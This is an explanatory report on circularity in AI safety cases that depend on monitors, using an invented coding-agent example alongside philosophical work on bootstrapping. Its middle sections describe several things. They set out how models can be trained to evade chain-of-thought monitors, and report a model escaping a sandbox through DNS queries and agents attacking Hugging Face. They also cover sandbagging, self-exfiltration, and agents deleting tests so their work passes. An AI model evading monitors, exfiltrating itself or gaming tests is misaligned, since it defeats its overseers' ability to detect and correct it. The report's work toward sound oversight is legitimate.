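# Circularity and independence in safety cases that use a monitor

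## What a monitor contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment, and researchers have recently begun to work out how to write them for AI systems. Many of the cases proposed for AI depend on a monitor, an automatic or human process that reads a system's behaviour, reasoning or internal activity and reports suspected misconduct. Misconduct is anything the developer has forbidden, such as deceiving a user or leaving the computing environment assigned for a task.

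A safety case that uses a monitor can be circular. A developer may trust the monitor because the system seems well behaved, and trust the system because the monitor raises no alarms, with no independent evidence for either belief. Whether a particular case has this fault depends on the monitor's role in it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The most cited definition of a safety case comes from UK Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the argument to show that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment" (quoted in Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). A case for a coding agent that works inside a company's own repositories therefore does not cover the same model with live internet access. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, when regulators moved from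 prescribing measures to setting goals and leaving operators to show how they would meet them. Offshore oil and the railways also adopted them after disasters. Habli and colleagues concede that industries took up the method because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. They also concede that it can become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan.

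A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the agent rarely edits a test to make it pass". Evidence is a record, such as a test result, a log or an audit. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim.

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. In a small tree for a coding agent, the top claim is "this agent is acceptably safe for work on the company's code", and two claims below support it. The first, "the agent seldom commits misconduct", rests on the monitor's record from several months of work. The second, "when the agent does commit misconduct, the monitor catches it before damage follows", rests on the results of tests on the monitor. Each line connecting a claim to its support is a step that a reviewer may dispute. The monitor appears twice in the tree, as a source of evidence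 for the first claim and as the subject of the second.

### What monitors read

Monitors used on AI systems differ in what they read. Some read actions, meaning the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and the network connections it opens. Others read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer or action. Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, the numbers inside the network as it generates text. A monitor that reads actions may catch misconduct only once it is under way, one that reads the chain of thought helps only if the model writes out the relevant reasoning legibly, and a probe may fail on misconduct unlike its training examples.

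OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. The probes are meant to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and the investigative agent can reconstruct the order of events and run code in isolation to check it. Frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the system, adds that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity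 that the probes did not flag.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes for a narrower purpose. The probes act as a first filter ahead of a language model, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that both systems target misuse by people, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A developer therefore cannot use these systems' test results to show that a probe would catch a model misbehaving unprompted.

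How well monitoring works depends on the monitored system as much as on the monitor. Researchers use the term monitorability for how far a system's misconduct can be detected from what the monitor can read. For example, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that doesn't. A new version of a model may be more or less monitorable, so earlier measurements of the monitor's accuracy may no longer hold.

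### Flags, ground truth and rates

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a coding agent completes 100,000 tasks. Its monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm misconduct in 200 of those. OpenAI runs a similar monitor over its internal coding agents, and AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT 5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that the company calls the programme an early pillar of a safety case.

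A flag is the monitor's report that a particular piece of behaviour looks unsafe. Ground truth is the correct label for a case, misconduct or not, established by something other than the monitor under test. In the example, the reviewers supply these labels, and for now we can treat their verdicts as correct. But they have reviewed only 1,000 tasks, so the remaining 99,000 have no label.

Three rates describe how the monitor and the agent perform:

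- Sensitivity is the share of real misconduct that the monitor flags. One minus the sensitivity is the miss rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases in which misconduct really occurs.

Calculating any of them requires the number of tasks in which the agent committed misconduct and the monitor raised no flag. The example does not include that number, so the table uses three assumed values.

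| Misconduct missed (assumed) | Misconduct flagged | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, not flagged | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 99,000 | 100% | 0.80% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 200 | 800 | 98,800 | 50% | 0.80% | 0.4% |
| 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 97,200 | 10% | 0.82% | 2.0% |

All three rows fit the record exactly. The false-alarm rate hardly changes between them, because a few hundred more or fewer harmless tasks barely change the total. Sensitivity and prevalence both change tenfold, in opposite directions. One flag in five is correct in every row. Readers easily mistake this figure for the monitor's accuracy, but it describes only the flagged tasks.

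The algebra is short. Confirmed flags as a share of all tasks equal prevalence times sensitivity, so here

prevalence × sensitivity = 200 / 100,000 = 0.002.

The record lets us estimate only the product of the two unknown factors. More months of the same record would make that estimate more precise but would not determine either factor.

### Safeguard and instrument

A monitor can work as a safeguard by raising a flag that leads a person or an automated system to stop the agent. Diario TI describes a case from September 2026 in which a model in an OpenAI training run used DNS queries, the lookups that turn web names into addresses, to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Stopping the agent quickly matters as much as detecting the problem. Under OpenAI's rules, teams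 should pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that a central system called Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

A monitor can also serve as a measuring instrument. The developer collects its readings and draws conclusions about the system from them, and nobody needs to intervene. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags across the steps of a training run and using them to help decide whether the run should continue unchanged. The same hardware and flags may be used for both intervention and measurement, which is one reason people confuse the two.

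Both roles need a known sensitivity. For the safeguard, the number of tasks in which misconduct gets past the monitor is

number of tasks × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity),

which gives 0, 200 or 1,800 in the three rows of the table. Those are best cases, since they assume that every flag leads to a timely stop. For the instrument, prevalence equals 0.002 divided by sensitivity, so an error in the sensitivity passes straight into the conclusion about the agent. The limiting case has occurred. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began, Diario TI notes, in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI did not have its misalignment monitors switched on. With a sensitivity of zero, the absence of flags was uninformative, and it would have looked the same had the agents behaved perfectly.

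The roles part company over what the readings may go on to support. A safeguard claim is conditional: if the agent commits misconduct, the monitor will catch it in time. The natural evidence for that is a seeded test, in which testers deliberately place known misconduct in the material to see whether the monitor flags it. How often the agent misbehaves in ordinary work does not enter into it. An instrument claim is about the agent itself, and once a developer has derived such a claim from the readings it is available as a premise about the monitor. With the coding agent the reasoning would go like this:

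1. Reviewers confirmed misconduct in only 200 of 100,000 tasks.
2. The agent therefore seldom commits misconduct.
3. The 99,000 unflagged tasks therefore contain next to none.
4. The 200 confirmed cases are therefore nearly all there were, and the monitor's sensitivity is close to 100%.

The move from step 1 to step 2 already relied on the assumption that the monitor's sensitivity was close to 100%. If the bottom row of the table were true, and the monitor missed nine cases in ten, a developer could still write the same four lines from the same record. This is circular validation, in which the monitor's accuracy is supported by a claim about the system that itself rests on the monitor's readings. Independent validation, by contrast, is evidence for the monitor's accuracy that would still hold if every reading used to certify the system were removed.

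A safety case that presents its monitor purely as a safeguard can become circular in the same way. A developer who cites six months without a serious flag as proof that the safeguard works is also using the monitor as a measuring instrument.

### Schulz's two-part case

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) is the most detailed plan for building a safety case on such monitoring, and it includes both roles. It starts from four kinds of argument distinguished in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). A developer may argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy enough not to choose one, or that another, trusted AI vouches for it. Chain-of-thought monitoring could support a control case as a safeguard during deployment. It could also support a trustworthiness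 case as an instrument for testers, who try hard to provoke misconduct before release and read the system's reasoning for signs of bad intent.

Either way, the developer treats the absence of certain thoughts from the text as strong evidence that the model does not have them, and Schulz grants that research has undermined this assumption. Considerations missing from the chain of thought can determine the model's answer, and the written reasoning can be a justification after the fact. A better reader would not solve this problem, because the model may never have written down the incriminating thought.

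Schulz's solution to the problem relies on a distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew. On an easy task, the chain of thought may be mere rationalisation. On a task too hard to complete without intermediate steps, the model needs the text as working memory, and current models then report their steps faithfully. Schulz's safety case therefore has two parts. The developer first shows that the model lacks the dangerous capability without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would detect any dangerous use of the chain of thought. If both hold, the model can cause the harm only by reasoning in text that the monitor can read. Schulz sketches this argument for self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's servers. The reasoning need not be faithful in every respect, and may include irrelevant remarks, so long as the model cannot plan the dangerous act unseen.

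Testing whether a model has the capability without a chain of thought takes more than deleting its reasoning. A model barred from its usual scratch space can still reason in its reply to the user, in which case the test overstates what it can do unaided. The test can also understate this, because models gain some computation from meaningless filler text and may underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

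For the detection part, Schulz favours giving the model more and more help in evading the monitor. Testers first explain the monitoring to it, then suggest ways of hiding its reasoning, give it private space to plan, use an automated search to improve its strategies, and finally train it by reinforcement learning to evade the monitor. In the experiments he cites, enough of this training led to complete evasion. He concludes that a control case must hold even when the model has every kind of help a prompt could supply, because a deployed model may well come across such advice. A trustworthiness case can meet a lower standard, since the monitor has to work only during testing.

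The design helps avoid circularity because its capability part rests on performance tests, which don't use the monitor. But if the developer rules out sandbagging because the chain of thought showed no plan to underperform, the capability part depends on the monitor too. The design also suits serious, difficult acts better than minor ones. A coding agent needs little written reasoning to delete a failing test, so the capability part would fail for much of the misconduct in the running example. Schulz's sketch includes a box for the monitor's sensitivity, meaning its ability and propensity to flag readable reasoning about exfiltration, but he leaves the contents of that box to existing work on control.

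### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

Developers have begun to ask for such documents before training continues, not only before release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and incident investigation. They apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

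They call for technical work on alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should fix training environments that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. The automated graders that score a model in training should not see its chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to evade the monitor that reads it.

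*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the operational rules. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each hold a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the contents. If a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. A run also pauses automatically when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

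The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that the list relied on enumerated risks. He also wanted an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if something prevented it or the model strategically gave it up. This is partly a disagreement about what counts as ground truth. If reviewers adopted his rule, they might confirm more than 200 of the coding agent's 1,000 flags, which would change every rate in the table.

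Raj reports that by November OpenAI had moved beyond guidelines and required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. For the monitor, the September guidelines ask for high recall (also called high sensitivity), which here means recall for known types of misconduct. Testers can seed examples of a known type and count how many the monitor flags. They have no examples to seed for types that nobody has yet described, and for those types a developer will be most tempted to treat the absence of flags as a substitute for a test.

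## Tracing the argument to find circular support

Circular support is easy to see in a four-line argument. In a real safety case, the claim about the agent may be in one chapter and the labels for the monitor's test in an appendix that another team wrote. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing safety cases automatically, points out that developers tend to bundle them into documents of several hundred pages. A reviewer therefore needs a procedure that does not depend on noticing circular support while reading.

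### The procedure

1. List every claim about the monitored system and every claim about the monitor, one sentence each. Include claims that the argument needs but nobody wrote down.
2. For each piece of evidence, record who or what produced the labels, chose the cases, set the threshold (the score above which the monitor raises a flag) and built the tool.
3. Draw an arrow from each claim to everything it rests on, including the people, models and decisions in the record from step 2.
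4. Look for a path that follows the arrows and returns to its starting point.

A safety case can easily omit the claim that the monitor received the material at all. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) examines 18 cases from the software frameworks that pass messages and commands between a model and its tools. A monitor inside such a framework reads the framework's representation of an event, such as the text of a message. If the command is in a different field, the monitor raises no flag, even though it is still configured and nothing crashes. In some cases the detector worked, but its result never reached the part of the software that could act on it. A claim that the monitor received the material also needs to specify which runs it covers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its earlier monitoring did not cover all the training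 and inference runs that used tools.

Researchers who use language models as judges, with one model scoring another's output, offer a precedent for recording where evidence came from. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a template in which they report how they evaluated the judge's scores, which validity tests they ran and what the limits of the evaluation were. It also restates the principle from measurement theory that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores in a particular context, not to the test itself. So if a probe filtered weapons requests well, a safety case about a coding agent cannot assume that the probe will be as accurate there. Each entry in the record has to be concrete enough to draw as an arrow, so it should read "labelled by two engineers who did not see the monitor's scores" rather than "expert-labelled".

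A reviewer can decide whether a contribution needs an arrow by asking whether the evidence would be weaker if the other claim were false. Suppose the coding agent formatted the tables in a test report and an engineer checked them against the raw data. The result would stand even if the agent were dishonest, so the formatting needs no arrow. But if the agent also assigned the labels, the result depends on its honesty, and the reviewer should mark that dependence.

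In a small diagram, a reviewer can find a circle by eye. In a larger one, the reviewer can cross out every item that has no arrow leaving it, then every item whose arrows lead only to crossed-out items, and repeat the second step until no more items can be crossed out. If every item is crossed out, the diagram contains no circle. Otherwise, each remaining item has an arrow to itself or another remaining item, so following those arrows eventually leads back to an item already visited.

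Circular support can be hard to spot when each step relies on an earlier version of the monitor. Suppose the April monitor passed a test on March traffic, which counts as harmless because the March monitor cleared it, and the March monitor passed a test on February traffic in the same way. Each step leads to an earlier month, so tracing the argument never returns to the same claim. The reviewer has to trace it back to its starting point, which is either an outside test or an assumption that nobody checked.

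### The coding agent's case in circular form

Suppose the developer of the coding agent wants an accuracy figure for the monitor before the reviewers have reported on its 1,000 flags. To calculate one, the team has to label all 100,000 tasks, and it labels every task harmless because they are ordinary work by an agent with a good record. The 1,000 flags then count as false alarms and the 99,000 tasks without a flag count as correct verdicts, which gives the monitor an accuracy of 99%. The team then cites the absence of flags as evidence that the tasks were harmless.

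| Item | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent seldom commits misconduct in ordinary work. | B, C |
| B | The monitor raised no flag on 99,000 of 100,000 ordinary tasks. | The logs |
| C | A task without a flag is almost always harmless. | D |
| D | The monitor's verdict matched the label on 99% of the tasks. | The logs, E |
| E | All 100,000 tasks carry the correct label, "harmless". | A |

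The crossing-out method removes the logs and then B. The other four items remain, and the arrows between them form the path

A → C → D → E → A.

The monitor scores 99% only because every task was labelled harmless. With those labels, accuracy is one minus the share of tasks flagged, so a monitor that was switched off would score 100%. When the reviewers confirm misconduct in 200 of the flagged tasks, they also show that the test counted 200 correct detections as errors.

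Even if the labels were correct, the accuracy figure would not show how well the monitor detects misconduct. In the three rows of the earlier table, where sensitivity was 100%, 50% and 10%, accuracy over all tasks would be 99.2%, 99.0% and 97.4%. Because most tasks are harmless, missing nine in ten cases of misconduct lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with missing none.

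This case would look sound in the developer's own diagram. The diagram would show two supports for claim A and a test report supporting claim C, but nothing supporting the report itself. A reviewer would find item E only by asking who labelled the tasks in the test.

### Six ways the circle forms

1. Labels taken from the monitor or from the signal it reads. A developer tests a chain-of-thought monitor on transcripts that another model labelled by reading the same chain of thought. If the agent left its intention out of the text, both models miss it and the test counts their agreement as a success.
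2. Review of flagged cases only. Reviewers examine 1,000 flagged tasks, confirm 200 and report 200 cases of misconduct in 100,000 tasks. The flags determined which tasks they saw, so their count includes nothing that the monitor missed.
3. Ordinary traffic presumed harmless. A team needs harmless examples for training a probe and takes last month's traffic, since no incident occurred in it. If that traffic contains undetected misconduct, the training makes the probe less likely to flag the same misconduct later.
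4. A threshold tuned until the flags look acceptable. The monitor at first flags 5,000 tasks, and the team, convinced that the agent cannot be that bad, raises the threshold until 1,000 remain. The lower number then goes into the safety case as evidence of good behaviour.
5. The monitored model helping to build or grade the monitor. The coding agent writes part of the monitor's code and grades a sample of its verdicts. Trust in the monitor now requires that the agent did this work honestly, which is the kind of thing the developer wanted the monitor to establish.
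6. The system trained or selected on the monitor's readings. A developer trains five versions of the agent and releases the one with the fewest flags. That version may commit the least misconduct, or it may commit the sort that the monitor detects worst.

Teams borrow labels partly because good ones are scarce. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks such examples. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own. With the coding agent, an engineer can verify that a test file has disappeared, but it is much harder to establish that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The label entries therefore deserve the closest reading when the misconduct is defined by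 the agent's intent.

Selective review is often a sensible design that people later use for the wrong purpose. In OpenAI's multistage system, staff review the activity that the automated stages escalate, which focuses their time where it may prevent harm. But a count of their verdicts gives little information about the activity that wasn't escalated. OpenAI also sends a random sample of unflagged activity to its model-based reviewer. This makes the result less dependent on the probes, but the argument then relies on a claim about that reviewer's accuracy.

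The most direct charges of circularity concern models that help to build or grade monitors. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's report on its tests of the model. According to the post, the card discloses that Opus 4.6 helped to debug its own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. The card names the risk that a misaligned model could influence that infrastructure, and adds that Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals. The post calls this reassurance circular. To check this, a reviewer would have to trace whether the evidence about the model's goals came through the infrastructure it had debugged, which would make the argument circular, or from tools it never touched.

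*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further and argues that when a language model judges the output of language models, the justification is circular by construction, and neither a better model nor calibration can fix this. This is too strong for monitors, because the labels in a seeded test come from what the testers planted, so the monitor's detection rate is informative even if the monitor and the agent are copies of one model. The objection still holds in part, since the two copies may share a blind spot for misconduct that nobody thought to plant. The question will come up more often, because OpenAI expects models to soon drive most of its security work, including defence against other models.

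Developers can train a system on a monitor's readings without meaning to. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which concerns search systems graded by language models, describes this kind of circularity. Even when a system's developers and evaluators work separately, the evaluator's method can leak into the system through training data, design choices or shared rules of thumb. The paper proposes measuring the effect by comparing the automatic ranking of systems with a ranking by people. For the coding agent, human reviewers could rank the five versions on a common random sample of tasks. If they ranked the version with the fewest flags well down the list, its flag count had made it look better than it was.

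Reward models, which score a model's output during training, can cause the same leak. OpenAI reports that it is improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. A reviewer should ask whether the reward model and the monitor were trained on the same labels. OpenAI's later rule that graders should not see the chain of thought protects a monitor that reads the chain of thought, but not one that reads the same actions as the grader.

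### Circular argument in the taxonomy of fallacies

In 2006, well before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI system, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for engineers without training in logic, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They drew on five general catalogues of fallacies, by Damer, Curtis, Dowden, Pirie and Govier, and on their own reading of three published safety cases. These covered closer vertical spacing of aircraft over Europe, a Swiss repository for radioactive waste and, in a preliminary study, European airspace as a whole. The researchers merged near-duplicates and left out causal fallacies, errors of formal deduction, and emotional appeals and deliberate deception, which they assumed safety arguments do not contain.

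They first tried Damer's division into relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, but abandoned it because users had to know what was wrong with an argument before they could look up the fallacy. Their eight categories follow the types of argument a reviewer meets: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence and linguistic fallacies. Circular reasoning is listed first, and they suggest that a reviewer might begin by checking an argument's structure for it.

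Both entries in the category apply to monitors. A circular argument uses its own claim as a premise, as in the path from A back to A. A circular definition makes the claim trivially true. A team that defines misconduct as "activity the monitor flags" commits this second fallacy, because the monitor's sensitivity is then 100% whatever the agent does.

Greenwell and colleagues list a related fallacy, "arguing from ignorance", under unsupported assertions. It means supporting a claim by the lack of evidence against it. They make an exception for an argument that cites a sufficiently exhaustive search for such evidence. If a reviewer accepts six months without a serious flag as that search, the argument depends on the monitor's sensitivity in another place, because the monitor did the searching. The reviewer must trace that dependence too.

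The two authors who read the three safety cases found 45 fallacies, none of them circular arguments. This is weak evidence that circular arguments are rare. In both airspace documents they examined only the diagrams, nine pages in one and two in the other, which would not have shown circularity that depended on where some test data came from. They also agreed on only 4 of the 29 fallacies they recorded in the aircraft-spacing case, partly because one of them stopped marking an inference that kept recurring.

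### Automatic and formal detection

Most of those diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation, in which rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence, and arrows lead from a claim to its support. Software can check that the arrows obey the rules, that every path ends in evidence, and that no path returns to its start. But the notation treats the text inside each shape as a black box, as Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues observe in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. If a claim reappears lower down in other words, the software treats it as a different claim and misses the circularity.

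Their remedy is to translate the text into predicate logic, a formal language for stating that objects have properties or stand in relations. They read the preliminary European airspace study, counted its frequent terms and built a small vocabulary from them. "System x is safe" becomes isSafe(system(x)), and "the process of system x meets standard y" becomes meetStandard(processOf(system(x)), standard(y)). Their example of a circular argument has two rules:

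isSafe(system(x)) ⇒ meetStandard(processOf(system(x)), standard(y))

meetStandard(processOf(system(x)), standard(y)) ⇒ isSafe(system(x))

The software traces each conclusion back through its supports and reports any matching expression among them. It can do this however many pages separate the two, which helps with a problem that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in manual review. They built the software into an existing review tool but concede that they have not adequately evaluated it. As a first test, they suggest running it on the cases that Greenwell's team had read. This would show little about how well it detects circular arguments, because Greenwell's team found none in those cases.

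In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon asks which errors a formal check could find. He defines a formal fallacy as one that remains visible when every term is replaced with a meaningless symbol. Begging the question is a formal fallacy because an argument with C as both a premise and the conclusion is circular whatever C stands for. Informal fallacies depend on meaning, which a proof checker cannot access. In Graydon's example, a logic program is given the premises that the fictional Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers, and it correctly derives that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The deduction is valid, but the premises use "bank" in two different senses.

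He surveyed twenty papers on formalising such arguments and found no substantial evidence in any of them that formalising helps. None of the seven kinds of fallacy that Greenwell's team had found was strictly formal. Nobody knows how often human reviewers overlook formal fallacies, so he proposes having volunteers review an argument and counting the ones they miss. He is also concerned that managers and mechanical engineers who have to use a safety case may be unable to read it in symbols. For a monitor-based case, the argument for using software is somewhat better than his survey suggests, because circular support does have a formal version. Checking for closed paths also leaves the text readable, since the check needs only the list of arrows.

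### Why software misses a circle in the labels

In the coding agent's case, a program that searches for closed paths can find the circle only if item E is in the diagram. If the authors enter "all 100,000 tasks are harmless" as a claim and record that it rests on the agent's good behaviour, the program will report the circle. If they enter "test report: 99% accuracy" as a piece of evidence, the path ends there, because arguments in this notation are supposed to stop at evidence and the software has no instruction to check what the evidence depends on. The dependency on A comes from how the team filled in the dataset's label column, which this diagram does not show.

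Rushby, one of the researchers in Graydon's survey, proposes a more thorough use of proof tools, in which a reviewer temporarily removes an assumption and sees where the proof fails. This resembles the definition of independent validation, in which a reviewer would delete every reading used to certify the agent and check whether the claim about the monitor still follows. In the coding agent's case, the claim would still follow when it should not. The program would delete item B but keep the test report, because nothing in the file connects the report's labels to the agent's record.

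Different names can hide the connection even when the authors have written it down. The test report may call its tasks "vetted baseline traffic" while the operations team calls the same tasks "monitor-cleared traffic". A program treats these names as two separate symbols, so it cannot trace the path from one to the other. In the opposite mistake, as in the Desert Bank example, one word has two meanings. "Harmless" may mean "a person checked it" in one chapter and "no flag" in another, and the proof can switch between them without the program reporting an error. A fixed vocabulary like that of Yuan and colleagues reduces such mistakes, but the person translating the text into it still has to know that the two names refer to the same tasks.

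A practical approach is for people to open each piece of evidence, ask the four questions about its origin and add the answers to the diagram as items with their own arrows. Software then searches the enlarged diagram each time the case changes. Assurance 2.0, an existing framework for writing assurance cases, lets people record what they find as defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies a logic engine to cases written in this framework. A reviewer could attach the defeater "The test labels may rest on the monitor's own readings" to any accuracy figure by default, and leave it there until somebody produces the labelling record.

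Language models may do some of the reading. *LLMs as Judges* turns rules for reviewing assurance cases into prompts and tries them on four models. Unlike a proof checker, a language model can read the appendix that describes how the labels were produced. But if the developer uses the monitored model or a closely related one for the review, the review's origin should be recorded along with that of the other evidence.

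## Deciding whether mutual support is a defect

A closed path in the diagram means that two claims depend on each other, but some arguments of that shape are sound. For example, engineers may use the coding agent's logs to find faults in the monitor and the monitor's flags to find gaps in the logs, and both can improve as a result. The monitor's 99% accuracy figure also came from a closed path, but it is worthless. A reviewer can tell these cases apart by asking what evidence for the monitor remains without the disputed readings, and whether the validation could have failed.

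### The removal test and the could-it-fail test

In the removal test, the reviewer crosses out every reading that the developer used to certify the agent, along with everything derived from those readings, and looks at what still supports the monitor. Crossing out a reading means no longer assuming that it was correct, so the reviewer can't infer from the lack of a flag that there was no misconduct. An engineer may still compare the fact that the monitor raised no flag on a given task with what the agent did there.

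In the coding agent's case, removing the 100,000 readings leaves no evidence. The "harmless" labels depended on those readings, and without the labels the accuracy figure can't be calculated. If engineers had instead planted 50 test deletions in old transcripts and the monitor had flagged 45 of them, that result would still hold without the readings, because the engineers know which transcripts they altered.

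For the could-it-fail test, the reviewer must name a specific fault that the monitor might have and ask whether the validation would have come out badly if the monitor had that fault. The validation with the "harmless" labels could have exposed an oversensitive monitor, since one that flagged 30,000 tasks would have scored only 70%. But no task carried the label "misconduct", so missing misconduct could not lower the score.

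A validation can pass the removal test even if the monitor was bound to succeed. Suppose the monitor searches for a particular delete command, and the testers plant misconduct only by inserting that command. Their result doesn't depend on the agent's record, but anyone who had read the monitor's code could have predicted it.

### Repeating a conclusion and relying on it

Philosophers have studied arguments of this kind for decades, mostly arguments about perception and memory. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls an argument logically circular when its conclusion is among its premises. Such an argument is valid, since any statement follows from itself, but it cannot establish anything. He calls an argument epistemically circular when its conclusion is not among its premises, but the person making the argument has to rely on the conclusion to accept the premises.

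His example is a track record for the senses. Someone lists many occasions on which a person believed, from looking, that a tree was there, and notes each time whether one was. Perhaps 97% of the beliefs turn out true, and the lister concludes that sense perception is reliable. No premise mentions reliability, but the lister checked each belief by looking, and so trusted perception throughout.

The coding agent's case is logically circular when written out in full, because claim A, that the agent seldom commits misconduct, is among the supports for claim A. With a small change, it would be epistemically circular instead. The team could leave out the agent's record and argue for each task that the monitor raised no flag, so the task was harmless, so the monitor was right. No later sentence in that argument restates an earlier one, and software that looks for repeated expressions would find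 nothing. A reviewer would have to add the missing arrow from "this task was harmless" to "the monitor is accurate".

### The driver and the fuel gauge

The standard example of a method used to establish its own reliability is a driver called Roxanne, whom the philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, retells her story. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works, although in fact it does. Each day she reasons as follows:

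1. The gauge reads "F".
2. The tank is full.
3. On this occasion, the gauge matches the tank.

On other days the gauge gives a different reading, but she always reaches the same third step. After many days she concludes that the gauge has matched the tank every time and is therefore reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge, but explaining why is difficult.

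Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. On this view, the first step is justified because Roxanne's eyesight is reliable. The second is justified because the gauge is reliable, even though she has no reason to trust it. The rest is deduction and ordinary generalisation. Titelbaum shows that the generalisation isn't essential. In his variant, Roxanne knows beforehand that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so one look is enough for her to "prove" that it is always right.

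The removal test shows that step 2 is the weak point. Roxanne can keep her belief about what the gauge reads, because she looked at it, but the gauge is her only evidence about the tank. If she measured the fuel with a dipstick, step 2 would have independent support, and the comparison in step 3 would be evidence of whether the gauge is accurate.

Titelbaum's diagnosis is close to the could-it-fail test. He thinks one thing wrong with Roxanne's procedure is that it is a "no-lose investigation". In such an investigation, as he defines it, the investigator starts with no justification for believing some proposition, here that the gauge is reliable. She also knows at the start that the investigation will not leave her with justification for believing the proposition false, and that if the proposition is true, the investigation will leave her with justification for believing it. He argues that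 no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation, apart from some odd cases involving, for example, memory loss.

He illustrates the definition with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is right and convincing inventions if it is wrong. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king has no better reason to believe the rumour than before, because he arranged to hear the same kind of story either way. A developer who counts an unflagged task as a correct verdict has made a similar arrangement.

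The definition also clears up an ambiguity in the word "could". A reviewer should judge whether a test could have failed by what people were entitled to expect before the result came in. Titelbaum gives the example of a person drilling for oil at a spot where there is oil. The drilling is certain to succeed, but it is a proper investigation because the driller doesn't know that. Likewise, a fair seeded test of an accurate monitor is a proper test, even though the monitor was always going to do well.

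Vogel had considered a complaint like this and was not persuaded. He pointed out that the process by which I know that I am conscious can return only one verdict, yet is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that this case fails his first condition, because I never lack that knowledge and then set out to get it. A new monitor does start out without justification, so the complaint still applies to it.

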